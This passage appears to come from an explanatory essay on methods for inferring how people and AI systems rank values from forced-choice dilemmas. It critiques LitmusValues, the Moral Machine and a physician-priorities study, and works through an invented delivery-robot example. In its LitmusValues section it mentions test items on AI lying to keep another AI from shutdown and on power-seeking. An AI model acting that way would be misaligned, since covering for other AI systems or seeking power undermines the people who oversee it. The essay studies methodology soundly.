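| Harmlessness only | 3.7% |
| Both | 25.1% |

Nobody had asked the annotators how they would trade off helpfulness against safety. Which of the two the combined model appeared to prioritize depended on which comparisons went into it.

Hidden context does not always distort the ranking. If it adds the same kind of random variation to every option and the pairs are drawn evenly, Bradley-Terry orders the options by their average value to people. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee the correct order from comparisons alone, since a comparison does not show how strongly someone prefers the winner.

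### LitmusValues

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, May 2025) introduced LitmusValues, a test that ranks AI values. The researchers started with 1,040 yes-or-no questions about risky behaviour by AI systems, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed dilemmas, and the researchers drew 3,000 of them at random.

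Each dilemma has two actions. Claude listed the values that support each action and sorted them into 16 classes, such as Truthfulness, Care and Privacy. When a model picks an action, the values behind it are scored as winning against the values behind the other action, and Elo ratings for each value are calculated from these results. In one dilemma, an AI can report accurately that another AI is dangerous, or play down the danger so that patients keep a service they depend on. Claude labeled the first action Protection, Professionalism and Truthfulness, and the second Care and Protection.

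This scenario involves several rules, with Protection on both sides. A model may report the danger because it prioritizes honesty, professional duty or the safety of the people the dangerous AI might harm. Whatever the reason, its choice raises the scores for Truthfulness and Professionalism and lowers the score for Care. The 80 scenarios in the delivery robot example raised R's score in the same way.

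Whether such effects changed the published rankings depends on how evenly the dilemmas set the values against each other. The 16 classes form 120 pairs, so 3,000 dilemmas would oppose each pair 25 times on average, even with only one value on each side. The appendices give the definitions, the prompts and the ratings of 28 models, but not how often each pair is opposed or which values tend to appear on the same side. Anyone could count these from the public dataset.

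One of the paper's results suggests that the values are unevenly spread. Chiu and colleagues measured how often actions supported by each value involve risky behaviour. Actions supported by Creativity were 2.89 times as likely as other actions to involve seeking power, while those supported by Respect were only 0.21 times as likely. A model that avoids seeking power would therefore tend to rate Respect high and Creativity low, regardless of how much it prioritised either value. Creativity ranked near the bottom for all the leading models. Chiu and colleagues suggest that safety training may discourage exploratory values, but the models may equally have been rejecting the actions that the generator attached to those values.

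The format could also confuse the results, because the first action is always to do what the question proposes and the second is always not to. A model that habitually declines to act would raise the ratings of whichever values support restraint.

Chiu and colleagues cite consistency across settings as evidence for their rankings. They calculated separate rankings for the five most common settings, such as healthcare and education, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.762 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.692 for GPT-4o. These values are fairly high, but they don't rule out a lopsided generator. If the delivery robot's 100 scenarios came from five districts, each with 16 of the first type and 4 of the second, R would wrongly rank above G in every district and alpha would be 1.

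The comparison with what the models say about themselves has a similar weakness. Chiu and colleagues asked two models directly which of two values mattered more, covering every pair in both orders with five different wordings. Both models ranked Privacy 14th out of 16 in their answers, but first in their dilemma choices. Overall, the stated and inferred rankings had a slightly negative correlation. The researchers conclude that models' statements don't predict their behaviour, which may well be true, but the design of the two tests could explain part of the gap. The direct questions compare two values at a time and cover every pair equally often, while the dilemmas mix several values in unknown proportions.

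Differences between models are easier to trust than the ranking for any one model. All the models faced the same 3,000 dilemmas, so the generator can't be the only reason that Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but 10th or 11th for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models with higher ratings for Privacy, Respect and Truthfulness also tended to do better on HarmBench, a separate safety test, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.51. The ratings therefore reflect a real property of the models, though it could be a general tendency to refuse risky actions rather than a ranking of 16 values.

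The way LitmusValues works makes some distortion likely, but nobody has shown that it changed a particular rank. Even a small distortion could change some ranks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings for Protection and Wisdom are only six points apart, which predicts that Protection would win 51% of their matches.

### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. It reported an average marginal component effect (AMCE) for each of nine preferences. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

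The Moral Machine's generator is much more balanced than a language model that writes whatever a prompt suggests. Each visitor session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 are split evenly among six features of the characters: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and number. For each dilemma, the generator also randomizes whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. This prevents any feature from looking important just because it came up more often than the others.

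But most of the dilemmas focus on one feature of the characters at a time, so they seldom set youth directly against, say, social status. The order of the nine preferences comes mainly from comparing the sizes of separate effects, which depend on how large each contrast is. In the dilemmas about number, one group has one to four more characters than the other. Awad and colleagues calculated a separate effect for each difference, and the overall effect roughly matches the one for two extra lives. A generator that always added four characters could have produced a different figure, and perhaps a different rank for number. Nobody has shown that the choice of contrasts changed the order.

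The evidence on missing options is stronger. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore gender, age or status. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two surveys. One offered only the two unequal choices, such as saving men or saving women, and its results closely matched the Moral Machine's. The other added a third choice, to treat both groups equally.

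Of the people who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% would save women, but when equal treatment was an option, 97.9% chose it. These results are compatible if most people rank "ignore gender" first and "save women" well below it. In the forced choice, both options discriminate by gender, so the first rule favors neither, and the weaker preference decides nearly every answer. An observer who saw only the forced choices would report a strong preference for saving women and miss the rule that outranks it.

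Awad, Dsouza and colleagues pointed out in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that the word "kill" appeared in the two unequal choices but not in the equal-treatment choice. Bigman and Gray had already tested a version on 843 Americans in which the equal-treatment choice said the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. It was still 92.6% for gender and 84.7% for social status, but 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who were obeying the law.

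Awad and colleagues also let visitors adjust a slider for each preference after their 13 decisions, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment of both groups. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians. These four preferences were also weak in the Moral Machine's decision data. On the other sliders, most people favoured humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. The two sets of data clearly differed only on social status, where visitors favoured people of higher status in their decisions but equality on their sliders.

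The two teams therefore agree about gender, fitness and status, and disagree mainly about age, where roughly 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment. Neither method settles that disagreement, because Bigman and Gray's third choice sounds attractive, and each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced choices, which may have discouraged people from moving it to the middle. But the randomised experiment shows that adding an option can overturn the apparent preference on a question.

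It is less clear what people want when they choose the added option. Paulo, Bigman and their co-authors later argued that "equal" treatment can mean several things, and proposed asking about impartiality instead. A car could treat two people equally by picking one at random, or by always staying in its lane. A designer would have to offer these as separate options to learn which one respondents have in mind.

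### When a realistic mix is the right target

An uneven mix is sometimes the right one. If the two types of conflict really occur in a town in a ratio of 80 to 20, the delivery robot will protect R in 80% of the cases where R is at stake. An insurer who wants to know how often the robot will end up on the roadway needs this figure, and a set of balanced pairs would give the wrong one. De la Cuesta and colleagues argue for realistic profiles on the same grounds. An average over thousands of candidates who could never exist is of little use to someone who wants to know how voters treat women who actually run for office.

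The researchers who introduced the AMCE had recommended the uniform distribution as a default unless there was a strong reason to use another. Both choices are defensible, because the realistic mix predicts choices in one environment, while an even set of one-against-one scenarios shows the order of the rules, which also applies in other environments. If the robot moved to a town where conflicts were usually directly between R and G, the 80% figure would no longer predict its choices, but the order P, G, R would still predict every one.

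Language models that write scenarios tend to overuse some topics, so their mix is neither even nor realistic unless someone adjusts it. A realistic target may not even exist if the respondent is an AI system that nobody has deployed yet. For surveys with no natural target, de la Cuesta and colleagues recommend recalculating the results under several plausible distributions, and an observer can do the same with dilemmas. If R stays above G under every mix that the robot might plausibly meet, the choice of mix matters little for predicting its behaviour. If their order changes from one mix to another, the observer should report the mix along with the ranking.

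## Testing a scenario set before and after the answers are collected

An observer can find many of these faults before asking the robot anything, because they depend on the scenarios and the method of inference, which the observer already has. Few researchers run such checks. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviewed fourteen tests of the values or cultural leanings of language models and found that only three came with any statistics on whether their results are repeatable.

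The procedure below uses an invented set of 200 scenarios, of the sort a street simulator might produce for the delivery robot.

| Scenarios | One option | Breaks | Other option | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Go round an obstacle by the roadway | R | Take a longer route on the pavement | T |
| 50 | Rattle over the cobbles | G | Take a longer, smooth route | T |
| 40 | Brake hard | G | Swerve onto the roadway and hit a pedestrian | P and R |
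| 20 | Brush past a pedestrian | P | Take a longer route round them | T |
| 10 | Carry ice cream across the roadway | R | Carry it over a distant footbridge | G and T |

### Counting the conflicts

The observer first counts how often each pair of rules conflicts, and how often one option breaks both.

| Pair | One against one | Opposed, with another rule involved | Broken by the same option |
|---|---|---|---|
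| P, R | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| P, G | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| P, T | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| R, G | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| R, T | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| G, T | 50 | 0 | 10 |

The worst fault is in the top row: no scenario sets P against R, and the 40 that involve both put them on the same side. For three pairs, no scenario sets one rule alone against the other, so by the earlier theorem the set can't recover every ordering. The counts don't show which orderings it will miss, because scenarios with several rules may make up for some of the missing comparisons.

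The observer also lists how severe the violations are. Suppose the delays in the 80 scenarios that set R against T run from 1 to 8 minutes, with ten scenarios at each length, and every trip onto the roadway is equally long. These delays are all too short to distinguish the earlier robot, with its limit of 10.7 minutes, from a strictly ordered one.

A set of dilemmas may contain few direct conflicts between just two values. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 medical dilemmas about four values: autonomy, beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. By their published counts, each pair of values conflicts in at least 12 cases (justice against nonmaleficence) and at most 28 (autonomy against nonmaleficence). But only 11 cases involve just two values, so the six pairs share at most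 11 one-against-one scenarios.

A count doesn't show whether the labels are correct. Eight physicians relabelled the 50 cases without seeing the original labels, and their majority verdicts changed 38 of the 400 labels. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their analysis with the new labels, the order of values stayed the same for only 2 of the 12 language models tested, and the top value stayed the same for only 6. It is therefore worth having a second person label the scenarios before anyone answers them.

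### Planting the 24 orderings

Next, for each of the 24 orderings, the observer programs a simulated robot with that ordering, lets it answer all 200 scenarios, and runs the whole inference on its answers. The observer then checks which orderings the inference recovers.

| Result | Planted orderings |
|---|---|
| Comes back alone | P, G, R, T; P, G, T, R; R, G, T, P; G, P, T, R; G, R, T, P |
| Comes back with one rival | P, R, T, G and R, P, T, G; P, T, R, G and P, T, G, R; R, T, P, G and R, T, G, P; G, P, R, T and G, R, P, T; G, T, P, R and G, T, R, P; T, G, P, R and T, G, R, P |
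| Comes back with two rivals | P, R, G, T and R, P, G, T and R, G, P, T |
| Comes back with three rivals | T, P, R, G and T, P, G, R and T, R, P, G and T, R, G, P |

Orderings returned in the same group give identical answers to all 200 scenarios. A method that reports a single ordering can therefore be right for only one ordering in each group, or at most 13 of the 24 planted orderings.

The observer needs to plant all 24 orders, because a faulty set can appear to work if the observer plants only the makers' published order, P, R, G, T. Suppose the method breaks ties by following the makers' list. It returns P, R, G, T when that order is planted, but it also returns P, R, G, T for a robot with the order R, G, P, T, which would knock down a pedestrian to save a parcel.

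Planting an order also tests the scoring method. Ranking the rules by win rate gives P, R, G, T for a robot whose planted order is P, G, R, T.

Cognitive modellers, who study the mind by fitting mathematical models to behaviour, have long used this test and call it parameter recovery. In *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, Wilson and Collins (2019) describe how to simulate data from known parameters, fit the model to the data, and compare the estimates with the known values. They warn that success is a best case, because the simulated respondent follows the fitted model exactly and a real one probably won't. They also advise choosing known values in the range found among real respondents, since a method may work well in one range and fail in another.

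The simulated robots should therefore make mistakes too. If each answer has an independent 15% chance of being wrong, the majority of the ten ice-cream answers is still correct about 99% of the time, and the majority is correct even more often for the other four kinds of scenario. Random error is a minor problem for this set compared with the missing conflicts.

Chandak and colleagues tested their 50 dilemmas on simulated respondents, to whom they assigned 500 different sets of weights. The weights estimated from the answers were close to the assigned ones, with an average difference of 0.013 on a scale where 1 is a complete mismatch. But the conditions were easier than in the real study. Each simulated respondent answered every case 100 times, whereas the language models answered ten times and each physician once. The simulated respondents were also less decisive than the real models. Their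 weights added up to one, so they could never choose an option with more than 88% probability, while the typical language model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The test shows that the 50 dilemmas can separate the weights, but it doesn't show how precisely they can do so from one physician's answers.

### Telling weights from a strict ordering

The observer then adds simulated robots that weigh their rules, drawing each robot's four weights uniformly at random from all sets that add up to one. The observer calls a robot strict if at least one ordering of the rules fits all its answers. The table shows the expected results for the original 200 scenarios and for a redesigned set with eight scenarios for each of the 25 possible conflicts.

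| Simulated robot | Original set: judged strict | Original set: judged weighted | Redesigned set: judged strict | Redesigned set: judged weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ordering | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Weights | 93% | 7% | 37.5% | 62.5% |

The original set rarely detects that a robot uses weights. For about 9% of the weighted robots, it produces an ordering that contradicts their weights. For example, a robot with weights of 6, 4, 3 and 2 for P, R, G and T carries the ice cream across the roadway, because the roadway has a penalty of 4 and the footbridge has a penalty of 5. The only strict ordering that fits its answers is P, G, R, T, which ranks the goods above the roadway even though the robot gives the roadway more weight.

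Wilson and Collins call this test model recovery and the table a confusion matrix. The table gives the chance of each verdict for a known type of robot, but an observer with a real robot needs to know the chance that the verdict is right. If strict and weighted robots are equally common, a verdict of "strict" from the original set is right only 52% of the time, while "weighted" is always right. Wilson and Collins report a similar gap for five models of how people play slot machines. When players followed the most complex model, their method identified it only 30% of the time, but when the method picked that model, it was right 97% of the time.

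The redesigned set recovers all 24 orderings and raises the reliability of a "strict" verdict to 73%. To raise it further, the observer would also have to vary the severity, because the remaining weighted robots have weights that produce the same choices as a strict ordering.

### Choosing diagnostic scenarios

When there isn't time for all 25 conflicts, the observer should pick those on which the candidate rankings disagree. *Diagnostic Task Selection for Strategy Classification in Judgment and Decision Making* (Jekel, Fiedler and Glöckner, 2011) describes a routine for this. A program calculates how much the strategies' predictions differ on each question, averaged over all pairs of strategies, and selects the questions with the highest averages. It then checks that at least one selected question separates each pair, because a high average may come from a few pairs that are easy to tell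 apart.

That last check would have caught the fault in the invented set, which has no scenario to separate 15 of the 276 pairs of orderings. A scenario that sets R against T has a high average because it splits the 24 orderings in half, but adding more such scenarios would never separate P, R, G, T from R, P, G, T, since both rank R above T.

Jekel and colleagues tested the routine on simulated people who chose between two options described by four yes-or-no cues. There are 40 distinct questions of this type, made up of the 25 conflicts and 15 questions in which one option is at least as good as the other on every cue. Each simulated person followed one of five strategies, including take-the-best, a weighted sum and pure guessing. Each answered six of the questions ten times each, with errors on 10% to 25% of answers.

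| How the six questions were chosen | Strategies identified from choices alone | With decision times as well |
|---|---|---|
| Most diagnostic | 76.1% | 93.4% |
| At random | 41.6% | 80.5% |
| Medium diagnostic value | 18.4% | 63.6% |
| Low diagnostic value | 18.4% | 35.5% |

With poor questions, 60 choices per person identified the person's strategy no more often than picking one of the five strategies at random. Decision times helped a great deal, but they are useful only if the observer knows how long each strategy should take. A robot's computing time may not depend on its priorities.

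This has affected research on the priority heuristic, a model of how people choose between gambles by checking a few reasons in a fixed order, much like a strict ordering. Jekel and colleagues point out that in 89% of the choices used to introduce it, the heuristic made the same prediction as an established rival model in which people trade the reasons off against each other. Its performance dropped sharply when later researchers used more choices on which the two models' predictions differed.

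Diagnostic questions are often unusual, and if they put a strategy at a disadvantage, people may abandon it during the test. Jekel and colleagues suggest mixing diagnostic questions with ordinary ones. The routine can distinguish only between strategies the designer has listed.

### Reporting every ordering that fits

If the observer skipped these tests and posed the original 200 scenarios to the real robot, three orderings would fit its answers: P, R, G, T; R, P, G, T; and R, G, P, T. The observer should report all three. In each of them R ranks above G and T comes last, but P ranks anywhere from first to third.

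Methods that fall back on a default hide this uncertainty. In *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) predict each choice by a vote based on many orderings that fit the answers. In their experiments, voting did better than over half of the single orderings that arbitrary tie-breaking could have produced. But a vote can't replace the list of orderings that fit. Two of the three orderings that fit the robot's answers put R above P, so a vote would predict that the robot hits a pedestrian to stay off the roadway.

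If the rules and labels are right, a complete list shows which orderings are still consistent with the answers. But if the robot uses weights rather than an ordering, and its answers happen to fit one, the list can't show that the ordering is wrong.

### Changing the default or the prior

With longer lists of rules or noisy answers, the observer may be unable to list every ordering. The observer can instead run the inference again with a different default, which takes little work. Schmitt and Martignon's procedure returns P, R, G, T if it breaks ties by the makers' list. If it uses the reverse of that list, the same 200 answers give R, G, P, T, and pedestrians drop from first place to third.

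The same is true of probabilities. An observer who starts with all 24 orderings equally likely ends up giving P, R, G, T, the order the makers published, a probability of one third. An observer who starts by giving that order 70%, and divides the rest equally among the others, ends up giving it 96%. The answers eliminated 21 orderings in both cases but couldn't change the relative odds of the other three, so most of the second observer's confidence comes from the makers' claim.

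This test misses errors that every version of the analysis shares. Chandak and colleagues refitted their data with three other statistical methods, and the language models' estimated weights barely changed. The physicians' estimates changed more, with one method raising the group's weight for autonomy from 44% to 56%. All of these methods used the original labels, so comparing them could not show how much the models' rankings depended on those labels.

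### Repeating the test with a second generator

A second generator can produce conflicts that the first never did, and it can separate a rule from details that always accompanied it in the first set. If the robot's inferred ranking changes, the observer compares the two conflict tables to find out why. The scenarios in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* would suit this comparison because they come from three language models.

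Rewording the same scenarios is a weaker test. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a language model ranked 15 countries on several traits. New wording produced a statistically significant change in 8.9% of the ranks tested, while a new deployment context did so in 35.6%. The second generator should therefore vary the setting as well as the phrasing.

Published comparisons of scenario sources mostly look at how models rank, which is easier to keep stable than how rules rank. *EigenBench* (2025) scored five models for kindness on scenarios from three sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all three, while GPT-4.1 came third on one and last on the other two. Didenko and colleagues found that the order of the models they tested held up across roles, topics and languages, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

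A shift that affects every model equally doesn't change the order of the models, but it can change the order of the rules within each one. If a new generator lowers every robot's score on rule R by the same amount, the robots stay in the same order on R, but R may fall below rule G in all of them. The observer therefore has to compare the rankings of the rules directly.

### Predicting new kinds of conflict

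The usual check on a fitted model is cross-validation, in which the observer sets some answers aside and tries to predict them from the rest. If the observer sets aside 40 of the 200 scenarios at random, all three orderings that fit the robot's answers will predict every answer correctly, including the ordering that puts pedestrians third. This happens because the 40 scenarios contain the same kinds of conflict as the other 160 and lack the same kinds.

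Busemeyer and Wang (2000), in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*, proposed testing predictions on a new design instead. For the robot, this means using kinds of conflict that were not used in the fit. Setting P against R would immediately distinguish the order P, R, G, T from its two rivals. The order fitted to the robot with weights of 6, 4, 3 and 2 also fails this kind of test. That order, P, G, R, T, predicts that the robot will protect the goods when only R and G conflict, but the robot protects the roadway rule.

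A correct prediction supports a ranking most strongly when rival rankings predict a different answer. Even then, new yes-or-no conflicts can't distinguish a strict ranking from a set of weights that produces the same answers.

### A rule missing from the list

Tests run before the answers are collected can't detect a rule the observer never thought of, because the simulated robots follow only the listed rules. Wilson and Collins make the same point about comparing models, which shows only which of the models considered fits best.

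The scenarios where a ranking predicts the wrong choice sometimes show what it leaves out. Moshagen and Hilbig (2011), in *Methodological notes on model comparisons and strategy classification*, criticise researchers for treating all departures from a model as random and for not asking whether even the best model fits well. Suppose the robot takes the roadway in 10 of the 80 scenarios that set R against T. If those ten are exactly the ones with an 8-minute delay, the odds against a coincidence are more than a trillion to one, even though an error rate of 12.5% looks ordinary. Either the robot weighs delay against the roadway, or long routes break a rule that isn't on the list.

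When the analysis leaves out a rule, the remaining rules can still fit every answer. Suppose the robot's first priority is to save its battery, followed by P, R, G and T. In all 160 scenarios that involve lateness, the late option is also the longer route, so the robot always takes the other one. Four orderings fit its answers perfectly, and all four wrongly put punctuality (T) first. Cross-validation would also show no errors. A second scenario generator would reveal the mistake if it let the robot be late by waiting at a barrier, which uses no power. The robot would wait to save its battery, contradicting every ordering that puts T first.

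A designer who suspects such a rule can build it into simulated answers. Wilson and Collins simulated players who favoured one slot machine because of its position, and the fitted model recovered the players' other traits much more accurately once it included that bias.

Using a second generator won't reveal the rule to call a human operator first if that generator also leaves out the option to call. The observer has to let the respondent go beyond the listed options. Chandak and colleagues partly did this by removing the instruction to choose one of the two recommendations. The language models still picked one about 99% of the time, but the prompt still listed only those two. For the delivery robot, the designer could put a working call button in the simulator and see whether the robot uses it.
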